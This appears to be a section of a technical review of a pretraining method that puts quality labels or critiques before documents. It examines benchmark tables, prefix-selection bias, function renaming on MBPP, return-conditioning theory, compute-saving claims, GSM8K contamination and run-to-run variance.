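If a model was trained on labels, the user can put any one of the five labels before the prompt, or none. If it was trained on critiques, the user describes the wanted output in a sentence or two, leaves a blank line, and then writes the prompt. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders ways of training on written feedback by how much they compress it, from full critiques to a single score. Labels are near the compressed end, so they are easier to choose between but less expressive than critiques.

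### Searching for a prefix

Cui and colleagues tested their critiques on the benchmarks and kept the best, rather than choosing the most flattering one by default. They tested 27 critiques for mathematics, 23 for code, and all 50 for the Dolmino mixture. The mathematics set has 12 in the style of critiques for scores of 4 and 5, nine in the style of those for lower scores, and six short ones such as "High quality content."

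They compared the prefixes on the same benchmarks they used to report results, so the winner's score is probably somewhat too high. With 20 answers to each of HumanEval's 164 problems, random variation in the answers gives each score a standard deviation of up to 0.9 points. If all 50 critiques were equally good, the highest-scoring one could appear about 2 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of five equally good labels about 1 point better. A prefix can also happen to suit these 164 problems and not others.

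The search also covered the plain baseline, with "no prefix" as an extra candidate, so part of the bias cancels out in comparisons. Critiques can help even a model that was not trained on them. On the Dolmino mixture, the plain model averaged 46.8 when Cui and colleagues tried the labels and 49.6 when they tried the critiques. Most of the difference came from MATH (39.6 to 48.7) and HumanEval (37.2 to 46.0). Giving critiques only to the critique-trained model would have exaggerated the benefit of training on them.

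The critique-trained model averaged 55.7, against 53.1 for the label-trained one. Having 50 candidates instead of five may explain some of that gap, but not the difference on GSM8K, where the critique-trained model scored 59.5 and the label-trained one 41.2. On MATH, the label-trained model did better, scoring 51.6 against 46.5.

Luo and colleagues avoided searching for the best prefix by drawing a random comment for each test question from the positive feedback collected in training. Their results therefore reflect a typical favourable comment rather than the best of many. Another solution is to choose the prefix on one set of problems and report the score on another.

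### Results by label

The results below are for the model that continued training on Dolmino with only the Crane Math and Crane Code documents labelled. The MBPP figures come from a modified version of the benchmark, which is explained later.

| Prefix | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 49.2 | 46.8 |
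| [low] | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| [medium-low] | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| [medium] | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| [medium-high] | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| [high] | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.0 | 51.7 |

The average rises with each label up to [medium-high] and then falls by 1.4 points. Cui and colleagues used [medium-high] for all eight benchmarks in their main comparison. Choosing the best label for each benchmark would have raised the average only slightly, to about 53.6.

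They also point out that the average score with [low] is almost the same as without a label, and take this as a sign that the model has learned to associate the labels with quality. However, the average combines a loss of 9.7 points on GSM8K with a gain of 9.4 points on MBPP. The GSM8K score is better evidence for their view, because it more than doubles from [low] to [high].

Labels matter most when the model has to write out a solution. On MMLU, where it only picks an option, the scores stay between 48.7 and 51.0. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues found an equally small effect on multiple-choice tests. Putting "Quality Score: 5" before each question raised their model's average from 46.6 to 47.0. Almost all of the gain came from CommonsenseQA, where the model had been furthest behind the plain baseline.

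Cui and colleagues also trained separate models on Crane Math and SwallowCode, with labels on every document. They tested the first on mathematics and the second on code:

| Prefix | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| [low] | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| [medium-low] | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| [medium] | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
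| [medium-high] | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| [high] | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |

In mathematics, [low] is clearly the worst label and the higher labels perform similarly. Elementary texts score lower under the rubric, so [medium] might suit GSM8K's grade-school problems better than [high]. The Crane Math results fit this idea, but on Dolmino [high] was the best label for GSM8K, so problem difficulty is probably not the main reason.

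On code, [high] was the worst of the five labels on both benchmarks.

### Why the top label did badly on code

Cui and colleagues attribute this to the small share of SwallowCode with the label [high], about 3.5%, and to its narrow, template-like style. They also sorted the model's answers by outcome, using the training epoch at which each label did best:

| Outcome | HumanEval, [medium-low] | HumanEval, [high] | MBPP, [medium-low] | MBPP, [high] |
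|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 44.8% | 36.0% | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Ran but gave a wrong answer | 45.2% | 45.5% | 31.6% | 28.5% |
| Used an undefined name | 3.1% | 12.2% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Failed to import a library | 1.9% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 11.7% |

On MBPP, the model imported outside libraries missing from the test environment more often when prompted with [high] than with [medium-low]. These failed imports account for most of the ten-point gap. Among answers that ran to completion, 64% passed with [high] and 66% with [medium-low], so the logic was about equally good. A programmer with those libraries installed might hardly notice a difference between the two labels.

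Failed imports don't explain the gap on HumanEval, where imports failed less often with [high]. The gap almost exactly matches the rise in undefined names, while the share of wrong answers barely changes. An undefined name is a real bug in most settings, so [high] did make this code worse.

Cui and colleagues note that code for MBPP gets longer with each higher label, from an average of 915 characters with [medium-low] to 1,474 with [high]. But the model wrote 1,429 characters with no label, so long code is not unique to [high]. Their analysis of outcomes gives the unlabelled MBPP score as 47.8 rather than 40.1, so the benefit of a label on that benchmark is hard to state precisely.

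### The renamed functions

The labels failed much worse on the standard MBPP test. Each problem gives a short description and an example test, such as a line that calls `find_Volume(10,8,6)` and expects 240. The model writes a function, and the test program calls it by name. When Cui and colleagues ran the Dolmino model this way, it scored 49.6 without a label, 21.8 with [high], and 12.5 with [medium-high], which was the best label overall.

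The model had started to rename the functions. With [high], for example, it changed `find_Volume` to `calculate_triangular_prism_volume`. The new name is more descriptive, but the test fails because no function called `find_Volume` exists. The name was wrong in 58.3% of generations with [high] and in 3.9% without a label. Functions with the right name passed 53.9% of the time with [high] and 50.3% without a label. Functions with the wrong name passed 2.4% of the time with [high].

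The model may have kept the right names mainly on easier problems, so the pass rates for correctly named functions do not show whether the label improved the code. Cui and colleagues therefore built MBPP-Signature, in which the prompt also includes any necessary imports and the function's first line, with its name and arguments. The model only has to write the body.

| Prefix | MBPP | MBPP-Signature |
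|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| [low] | 25.3 | 61.5 |
| [medium-low] | 13.3 | 61.5 |
| [medium] | 13.3 | 61.3 |
| [medium-high] | 12.5 | 59.9 |
| [high] | 21.8 | 59.4 |

They call the original drop an artefact of the evaluation and use MBPP-Signature in all their other comparisons. This is fair as a judgement of programming ability, but the prompt did show the expected name and the model did not use it. The model's code would also fail for someone whose existing program calls `find_Volume`. The labels had made the model follow the conventions of its training documents at the expense of the prompt.

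### Quality, style and the presence of a label

With the signature supplied, every label raises the score by 7 to 9 points, and [low] does slightly better than [high]. The benefit on this benchmark therefore comes from having a label, regardless of its grade.

The likely reason is that only part of the training data was labelled, so any label in the Dolmino run is a sign of Crane Math or Crane Code. The SwallowCode model had trained on unlabelled general text before its labelled code, so a label could be a sign of code there too. With [low], the SwallowCode model's undefined-name errors on MBPP fell from 12.5% to 1.0%.

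Comparing no label with [low], and then [low] with the best label, roughly separates the two effects. In the Dolmino run, adding [low] changed the score by −1.3 points on MATH, +1.1 on HumanEval and +9.4 on MBPP. Moving from [low] to the best label added 15.3, 12.1 and 0 points respectively. The separation is imperfect because [low] also steers the model toward poor text, but the results suggest that the grade matters a great deal on MATH and HumanEval.

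Even there, a better score may reflect a more suitable style. A label such as [medium-high] covers everything its documents have in common, including how fully they explain each step, and a model that writes out its steps tends to make fewer mistakes. Luo and colleagues show how strongly such incidental features can affect results. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer mathematics problems and GPT-5-nano comment on the answers, then trained the model to produce each answer given its comment. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the results depended on the comment placed before the question:

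| Comment, in short | Correct answers | Answers containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| Correct, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% |

The original model scored 63.8%, so training on negative examples did not stop the model from doing well when given a positive comment. But a passing mention of superfluous code lowered the score by almost 15 points, even though the comment also called the answer correct. The instruction-tuned version of the same base model, told in its prompt which critique to expect, scored between 76% and 78% with each of the four comments. The strong response to comments therefore came from training on them, not just from their ordinary meaning.

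This is a reason to be careful with long critiques when using the model. A user who copies a critique that praises a document's expertise but complains about its teaching is asking for text that is expert but poorly taught.

### When asking for a good outcome works

Offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of past records, offers a theory of these limits. In methods such as Decision Transformer, the model learns which action $a$ followed each situation $s$ in records that ended with a total reward, or return, of $g$. At use, someone asks for a high $g$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data this produces the policy

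$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ describes how often each action occurs in the records. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reweighting. This is the Bayes' rule formula for a quality label again, with the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action and the label as the return.

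Because $\beta$ remains in the formula, the model can still often pick a common action that rarely succeeds. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the records contain a good action 10% of the time and a bad action 90% of the time. The good action succeeds in 90% of cases and the bad one in 10%. Both account for the same number of successes, so a model asked for success picks them equally often and succeeds half the time. Always picking the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

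A judge's mistakes can dilute the [high] label in the same way when most documents are shallow.

The main theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues limits how far the average result $J$ can fall short of the requested return $g$:

$$g - J \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of records with the requested return, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon$ is the largest chance, at any step, that the outcome differs from what the action normally leads to. The bound assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the target decreases as rewards come in. With one step and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.07 if 20% of the records have the requested return, and at most 0.31 if only 3.5% do. The bound is looser for rarer returns because a larger share of the records with those returns may have reached them by luck.

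When $\epsilon$ is zero and the requested return occurs in the records, a perfect learner achieves it exactly. Writing text is deterministic in this sense, since a program always appends the token it picked. With a consistent judge, a perfect learner asked for [high] would therefore always earn that label, though its text could still be wrong.

Real models also learn from limited data, and for them Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive another bound, in which the error from imperfect learning is again multiplied by $1/\alpha$. That factor is 5 for a label on a fifth of the documents and about 29 for the [high] label in SwallowCode. Both bounds describe the worst case, and a model can do better by applying what it learns from other labels. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments with a simulated moving point, models did well when the reward increased gradually towards the goal but failed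 when a ring of penalties around the goal made high returns extremely rare.

### Lucky outcomes

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) examines what happens when success depends partly on chance. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and two gambles. The first gamble gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the second never gives exactly 1. The training records contain all three choices equally often, so two thirds of the records with a reward of 1 come from the safe choice and one third from the first gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore takes the first gamble a third of the time and gets −0.17 on average.

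More data doesn't correct this, because lucky gambles still make up a third of the successes. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, a model conditioned on returns won about 60% of games, whether it was trained on all 5 million recorded steps or only 5% of them. Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if selecting records with that outcome doesn't change the probabilities of events in the environment.

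For documents, one source of luck is a judge that gives similar texts different scores. Another is information that the author had and the model lacks. Because the rubric rewards little-known facts, a model prompted with [high] may imitate specific claims without having learned the facts behind them, so it would get them right only by luck. This has not been tested for IXT, but the failed imports are a similar case, because the model copied a practice that works only where the libraries are available.

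Paster and colleagues address the problem by grouping records of similar behaviour and conditioning on each group's average return. The equivalent for documents is to average several scores from the judge, or to use a small annotator, whose predictions smooth out some of the judge's random errors.

### Making the top label more reliable

Requesting better output than the training data contain is risky. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that performance can follow the requested return up to about the best in the data and then drop sharply. Decision Transformer was more stable, apparently because it could ignore an unfamiliar request. When they changed the model to prevent this, its performance fell too. The five IXT labels avoid this problem because they all occur in training, but a user can easily write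 a critique with higher praise than any the judge produced.

Asking for top scores caused problems even within the range of the data, because those scores were rare. Nguyen and colleagues trained more often on records with high returns and added a penalty that keeps the model's actions close to the recorded ones when someone asks for an extreme return. Together, these changes improved one type of model by 18% on simulated walking and running tasks.

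In *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023) automatically scored every sentence pair in their training data and divided the pairs into ten equal groups, each with its own label. When they used the model, they gave it the top group's label. Their preliminary experiments had shown that unequal groups bias a model towards the most common label. With this scheme, the top label would cover 10% of SwallowCode instead of 3.5%, but it would include some weaker documents.

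It is also possible to strengthen a label at use. Fan and colleagues describe a method called classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without a label $c$ and exaggerates the difference:

$$p_\gamma(z \mid h) \propto p(z \mid h)\left(\frac{p(z \mid h, c)}{p(z \mid h)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is the same as supplying the label normally. At their usual setting of 1.5, a token that the label makes twice as probable has its probability multiplied by 2.8 instead of 2, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The method needs two predictions for every token, and it amplifies everything associated with the label. With [high] on code, that would probably include the outside libraries and the renamed functions.

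## How label-trained models compare with plain next-token training

A label-trained model does better with the right label than with none, but a developer also needs to know whether it does better than a model trained by plain next-token prediction. To test this, Cui and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same documents, one with Introspective Training (IXT) and one without labels. They started some pairs from scratch and others from checkpoints at 95 billion, 12 trillion and 18 trillion tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to one pair.

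Each plain model was tested with the same prefixes as its label-trained counterpart and with no prefix, and the scores below are the best of these.

### Results on a general mixture

The most complete comparison uses a 7.5-billion-parameter model and one run of about 106 billion tokens on the Dolmino mixture. Cui and colleagues started this run both from scratch and from the checkpoint at 95 billion tokens. In the table, "subset" means only Crane Math and Crane Code had a prefix.

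| Training | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, plain | 35.8 | 42.2 | 32.8 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 43.1 |
| From scratch, labels on subset | 50.2 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 42.7 | 48.7 |
| Continued, plain | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Continued, labels on subset | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| Continued, labels on everything | 68.5 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 56.4 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
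| Continued, plain, critiques tried at use | 29.7 | 48.7 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| Continued, critiques on subset | 59.5 | 46.5 | 54.9 | 60.9 | 50.9 | 55.7 |

The average also includes MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), ARC-Challenge (school science) and RACE (reading comprehension). The MBPP figures come from the modified version that supplies the function's name.

Labels on the subset raised the average score by 5.6 points from scratch and by 6.3 in continued training. Most of the gain was in mathematics and code. The four multiple-choice tests improved by an average of only 1.3 points from scratch and 1.4 in continued training, and ARC-Challenge fell by 2 points in the from-scratch run. Cui and colleagues still see the multiple-choice gains as a useful side effect, because they had labelled only mathematics and code.

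The reported labelled share of the data is 15%, but labels cover about 22% of the tokens the model trains on. The 15% is the combined share of Crane Math and Crane Code in the mixture's text, which the judge reads once. The training run goes through Crane Math 2.1 times, so Crane Math makes up 11.7% of the training tokens and Crane Code 10.5%.

Cui and colleagues chose these proportions to favour sources where they expected labels to be most informative. They trained the plain model on the same proportions, so the comparison is fair, but the gain from labels might be smaller on the original mixture.

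### Results on a single domain

Cui and colleagues also continued training from the 95-billion-token checkpoint on Crane Math alone or SwallowCode alone, for up to 16 passes. Every document had a prefix in these runs. The label results below use the best label for each benchmark:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |
| Labels | 52.1 | 49.0 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
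| Critiques | 46.8 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 47.5 |

Labels added 8 to 11 points over plain training on each benchmark. Using the [medium-high] label on all of them would have added 5 to 10. Critiques did worse than labels on three of the four benchmarks and worse than plain training on MBPP. Cui and colleagues attribute the MBPP result to the rubric's poor fit with code. They say they did not test how long or detailed a critique should be, or whether to mix critiques with labels.

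### How to read the compute multiples

The paper's best-known claim is that label training saves compute, by a factor of up to 2.8 in the single-domain runs and 1.8 to 3.1 for code on Dolmino. These factors come from graphs of benchmark scores against total FLOPs, including the judge's. Each factor is the compute the plain model needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the label-trained model needed to reach the same score. For example, the Dolmino run takes about $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, so if a label-trained model matched the plain model's final score after $1.55 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, the factor would be 3.1.

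This works only for scores that the plain model eventually reaches. In mathematics on Dolmino, the plain model never caught up, so Cui and colleagues instead report IXT's lead in points, which was 13.5 a quarter of the way through training and 10.7 at the end. A lead that shrinks with more compute looks more like a head start than a bend in the scaling curve, which is how they describe IXT's effect. The general benchmarks fit their description better, since the two models were about level at the quarter mark and 1.5 points apart at the end.

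Compute multiples can also make a small difference in scores look large. Suppose the plain model gains $b$ points each time its compute doubles, and the label-trained model is $g$ points ahead. The plain model then needs

$$2^{g/b}$$

times as much compute to catch up. With $b = 2$, a lead of 3 points gives a multiple of 2.8. A lead of 2 points gives 2, and a lead of 4 points gives 4, so an error of one point in either score changes the multiple considerably. Anything that adds points when someone uses the model, including a better prompt, also appears as saved compute.

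The single-domain saving of 2.8 times appears to leave out the training that both models shared. Sixteen passes through Crane Math take about $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, which the saving would reduce to $1.5 \times 10^{21}$. The shared training, on the first 95 billion tokens, took another $4.3 \times 10^{21}$. Including it raises the totals to $8.5 \times 10^{21}$ and $5.8 \times 10^{21}$, a saving of only 1.5 times. Developers can ignore the shared training only if they already have the checkpoint.

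Cui and colleagues also claim that, on a fixed corpus, IXT reaches scores that plain training cannot, because the plain model's HumanEval score levels off on SwallowCode. That ceiling is specific to the corpus and the prompt. A plain model trained on Dolmino scored 46.0 on HumanEval when a critique was placed before the prompt, higher than the SwallowCode model scored with any label.

### What a prompt achieves without labelled training

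Putting a well-chosen critique before the prompt raised the plain Dolmino model's average to 49.6 and cut the label-trained model's lead over it from 6.3 points to 3.5.

This comparison is harsh because there were far more critiques than labels to choose from. When both models get critiques, the one trained on them leads by 6.1 points. But a developer deciding whether to annotate a corpus should compare IXT with plain training at its best, which includes using a good prompt, since adding one takes almost no effort.

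The plain model scored 29.7 on GSM8K and 75.9 on RACE whether Cui and colleagues tried labels or critiques as prefixes. This suggests that the plain model did best on those two benchmarks without a prefix, and that they chose its prefix separately for each benchmark. The label-trained model used [medium-high] on all eight benchmarks, so the selection may have slightly favoured the plain model.

In the single-domain runs, the plain models also score almost the same in the label and critique comparisons. Either critiques did not help these models, or Cui and colleagues reused the earlier scores. If they reused them, part of the reported gain from critiques in those runs could come from prompting.

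### How much depends on GSM8K

Labelling everything matches subset annotation only because of GSM8K, so leaving that benchmark out changes the picture:

| Comparison with the plain model | Gain on eight benchmarks | Gain without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, labels on subset | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Continued, labels on subset | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Continued, labels on everything | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Continued, critiques on subset | 6.1 | 2.7 |

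(The 6.2 gain is the same result as the 6.3 above, before rounding.) Without GSM8K, the advantage of critiques over labels shrinks to 0.5 points, with averages of 55.2 and 54.7 on the remaining seven benchmarks. The critique-trained model also scores 2.2 points below its own baseline on MATH.

Cui and colleagues attribute the large gain on GSM8K to the benchmark's training questions in the mixture. Using those questions is legitimate because they are not test questions, but a gain of this kind is little evidence of how labels would help with unfamiliar problems. That is a reason to leave GSM8K out of the comparison, although dropping a benchmark after seeing the results can bias the conclusion.

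The mixture's history makes this explanation less certain. The original Dolmino included about 2.7 million tokens of GSM8K training questions, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an earlier open model. Cui and colleagues used the later version, which *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. For that version, the developers searched for and removed text that matched any part of their benchmarks, including training questions. They had found all of GSM8K in their data, yet a model trained after the removal did better on GSM8K than one trained before it. They attribute this to the leaked questions having a different format from the test.

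If Cui and colleagues used the cleaned mixture, the exact GSM8K questions should be gone. Many similar ones probably remain, because Dolmino still contains over 10 billion tokens of mathematics that its developers designed to improve GSM8K scores. In a short run with 5 billion of those tokens, the GSM8K score rose by 38 points. Full annotation labels this material and subset annotation does not, so a model trained with full annotation could associate labels with GSM8K-style problems without seeing any of the original questions.

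GSM8K scores in such runs also depend heavily on the format of the answer. In *Olmo 3*, adding special chat-formatting tokens to some training data lowered the score from 49.4 to 0, because the model wrote those tokens in its answers and the test program could not read the answers. The score was 46.0 when ordinary text replaced the tokens. Part of IXT's gain on GSM8K may similarly come from labels that encourage readable answers, rather than from better arithmetic. Counting the answers the test program failed to read would show how large that part is.

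### Whether the label marks quality or source

With subset annotation, a label also indicates that a document comes from Crane Math or Crane Code, so [medium-high] could help simply by making the model write like those two sources.

Crane Math and Crane Code are good sources to imitate. Their developers had a language model rewrite Python files and web pages about mathematics into clearer versions. In short training runs described in *Olmo 3*, Crane Math raised MATH scores by 18.5 points and GSM8K scores by 27.4 over the starting checkpoint. Crane Code raised HumanEval scores by 5.0 points with 5 billion tokens and by 13.5 with 12.5 billion. Gao and colleagues found that marking a source can also help by itself, with web addresses and even random strings as the marks.

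A control run would separate the two effects. A developer would put the same word, such as [crane], before every Crane document regardless of its score, train the model as before, and put that word before each test question. Any gain from IXT's labels beyond the gain in this control would come from the grades. Cui and colleagues report no such run. The closest test is in *Beyond URLs*, where Fan and colleagues used five fixed tokens, but these appeared on documents from every source and so could not distinguish one source from another.

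The existing results give a rough estimate of how the control would score. A model with one constant label should write like a mixture of all five grades, so it should score close to the average over the five labels. On the Dolmino model, that average is 50.8, compared with 46.8 without a label and 53.1 with [medium-high]. Marking the source would therefore account for about 4 of the 6.3 points gained with [medium-high]. The estimate assumes that the five grades are equally common in the Crane data, which is probably not exactly true.

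The run with labels on every source supports the same conclusion. Its Crane documents had the same labels as before, but having a label no longer distinguished them from other sources. The gain on MATH fell from 12.0 points to 0.2, and the gain on HumanEval from 13.3 to 2.3. However, noisier grades on the other sources could also explain these drops, by weakening what the model learns from the grades on Crane documents.

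The single-domain runs are better evidence that grades matter. A plain model just trained on up to 16 passes through Crane Math should already write in that style, so a label adds little information about the source. IXT still gained 8.2 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on MATH. With [low], the label-trained model scored 15.2 points below the plain one on GSM8K and 4.5 below it on MATH, which would be hard to explain if labels marked only the source.

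The evidence that the grades themselves explain the gain is weaker for code than for mathematics. On SwallowCode, the label-trained model beat the plain model by 8.9 points on MBPP and 2.9 on HumanEval even with the [low] label. Much of the gain in mathematics therefore seems to come from the grades, while a large part of the gain in code seems to come from having any label at all.

### Starting from stronger checkpoints

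Gains on a model trained for 95 billion tokens might disappear on one trained for trillions. Cui and colleagues tested this with a 12-billion-parameter hybrid model, which combines transformer layers with Mamba layers that summarise earlier text in a running state. They continued training it from checkpoints at 12 and 18 trillion tokens, using up to 34 billion tokens of Crane Math or SwallowCode with labels on every document.

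| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion tokens, before | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| After plain training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| After training with labels | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 18 trillion tokens, before | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| After plain training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| After training with labels | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

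When training started from a checkpoint that had seen 12 trillion tokens, the label-trained model beat both the plain model and the checkpoint on all four benchmarks. It scored 10.6 points higher than the plain model on HumanEval and 6.9 points higher on MATH, similar to the gains when training started from a model that had seen far fewer tokens.

Further training on Crane Math made a checkpoint trained on 18 trillion tokens worse at mathematics. GSM8K fell from 92.1 to 78.3 with plain training and to 87.5 with labels, and MATH fell from 77.6 to 66.1 with plain training and to 69.6 with labels. Training with labels did less damage than plain training, but a developer who wanted a good mathematics model would have stopped at the checkpoint. Crane Math was probably no better than the data the model had already trained on. These results therefore do not show that IXT improves mathematics in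 a strong model.

The HumanEval result is more convincing. Plain training on SwallowCode barely changed the score of the 18-trillion-token checkpoint, whereas training with labels raised it by 11 points. On MBPP, however, the label-trained model scored 4.3 points lower than the checkpoint.

Cui and colleagues also report that IXT from 12 trillion tokens scored 65.8 on HumanEval, higher than the 59.0 of the model trained on 6 trillion more tokens of general text. They suggest that early specialisation can be more effective than longer general training. In their experiment this held for code but not for mathematics, where the 18-trillion-token checkpoint was well ahead on both mathematics benchmarks.

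### After supervised fine-tuning

Most people use models that have gone through SFT, so a gain matters more if it lasts through that stage. Cui and colleagues started from the two Dolmino models, one plain and one label-trained, and fine-tuned each on three sets of examples. The set called General SFT covers many kinds of request, OpenThinker contains heavily filtered reasoning examples, and SFT > 4k contains only long examples. They averaged the scores over twelve benchmarks:

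| SFT set | Plain | Labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT | 36.5 | 37.7 | 1.2 |
| OpenThinker | 49.2 | 50.0 | 0.8 |
| SFT > 4k | 43.7 | 45.4 | 1.7 |
| SFT > 4k, pairwise labels | 43.7 | 46.1 | 2.4 |

The gains after SFT are much smaller than the 6.3 points before it. Cui and colleagues attribute this to people having already curated the SFT data, so its examples differ less in grade. The results for OpenThinker, the most filtered set, fit this explanation, with the smallest gain overall and a loss of 0.9 points on code.

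Another likely reason is that SFT gives the plain model much of what a label had given the other one. Before SFT, the label-trained model led by 11.5 points on GSM8K and 13.3 on HumanEval. After General SFT, it led by 0.1 and 1.4. The test procedures differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but both models improved greatly and the plain one improved more. If a label mainly helps a model answer in a suitable style, the worked examples in SFT can teach the same thing, and the lead before SFT would overstate how much better the finished model is.

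The label-trained model was trained with labels both on Dolmino and in SFT, so its advantage could come from either stage. Starting both SFT runs from the plain model would show what the labels in SFT contribute.

The gains are fairly consistent. With the rubric labels, the label-trained models did better than the plain next-token models in 26 of 36 comparisons on individual benchmarks, worse in seven and equally well in three. But some of the averages depend heavily on one result. On OpenThinker, a rise from 29.3 to 33.6 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, accounts for almost half of the gain.

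Small competition benchmarks give unstable scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each (a seed fixes a program's random choices) and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Cui and colleagues averaged 15 attempts per question on AIME, which should reduce the standard deviation to between 1.3 and 3.9 points per model. The difference between two models then has a standard deviation of 1.8 to 5.5 points, so a gain of 4.3 points could easily be luck. The 8.3-point gain with SFT > 4k on AMC, another competition, is harder to attribute to luck.

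### Variation between training runs

Training is also random, and repeating a test on the same model does not measure that randomness. Two models trained in the same way end up with different parameters if their starting values or the order of their training documents differ. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) measured this effect by training 7-billion-parameter models with several random seeds. It recommends preferring one training method to another only when the gain exceeds the variation between seeds.

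Cui and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so nobody can calculate how much IXT's results vary between runs. *Olmo 3* gives an idea of the size of such variation. Its developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model twice on their final mixture with different seeds, then merged the two models. The merged model beat one run by 2.9 points in mathematics and the other by 1.6, so the two runs differed by 1.3. On GSM Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K, they differed by about 3 points.

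Gains of 10 points on MATH or HumanEval are well beyond this range, but the gains on the multiple-choice tests and most of the gains after SFT are not.

One odd result in the main experiments suggests that GSM8K scores vary more than this. The plain model trained from scratch scored 35.8, while the one that had first been trained on 95 billion other tokens scored 29.7. The extra training should not have hurt, and it helped on all six benchmarks outside mathematics. A lucky or unlucky seed could explain the 6.1-point gap.

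But the label-trained models show the same pattern on GSM8K, with 50.2 from scratch and 41.2 after the longer training, and so do all the models on MATH. The cause may therefore be systematic. For example, a model trained only on Dolmino may be more likely to answer in the style of its mathematics sources. Whatever the cause, something other than labels changed GSM8K scores by 6 to 9 points, not much less than the 11.5 points that labels added in continued training.

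### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have published a replication of IXT between May and early December 2026. Castillo and colleagues continued this line of research in November, comparing a 400-million-parameter model with a useful control, a plain model of the same size and training recipe. They measured how strongly users could steer the model and how well that steering resisted attacks, so their results do not show whether IXT's gains in mathematics and code hold up.

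The closest independent tests are still the two earlier studies that used FineWeb-Edu's educational scores. Fan and colleagues found no gain from coarse scores, but fine-grained scores reduced the number of tokens needed, a saving equal to a compute multiple of about 1.7.

Fan and colleagues' model achieved that gain without being given a score when it was used, so it must have learned more from the same text. By contrast, the IXT model trained on Dolmino averaged 46.8 without a label, the same as the plain model. Cui and colleagues take this as confirmation that the label drives the improvement. It also means that the whole gain depends on a user or developer supplying the right prefix.

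## Labels compared with filtering, reweighting and rewriting

A developer who has scored a corpus can use the scores to label documents, decide which ones to discard, set how much each one counts in training, or choose passages for a model to rewrite. Quality labels therefore have to do better than these alternatives as well as plain next-token training.

### Five objectives on small models

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared five alternatives to plain training, using models with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to avoid three things: toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks PEP8, the language's style guide. All five methods use a score $R(x^i)$ for each segment $x^i$ of a document $x$, where a segment is a sentence or a line of code. Four of them have these objectives, which training maximises:

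| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| Filtering | $\log p(x)$ if the average of $R(x^i)$ exceeds $t$, otherwise 0 |
| Conditioning | $\log p(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n)$ |
| Unlikelihood | $\log p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$ for each good segment, and $\alpha \sum_j \log\left(1 - p(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\right)$ for each bad one |
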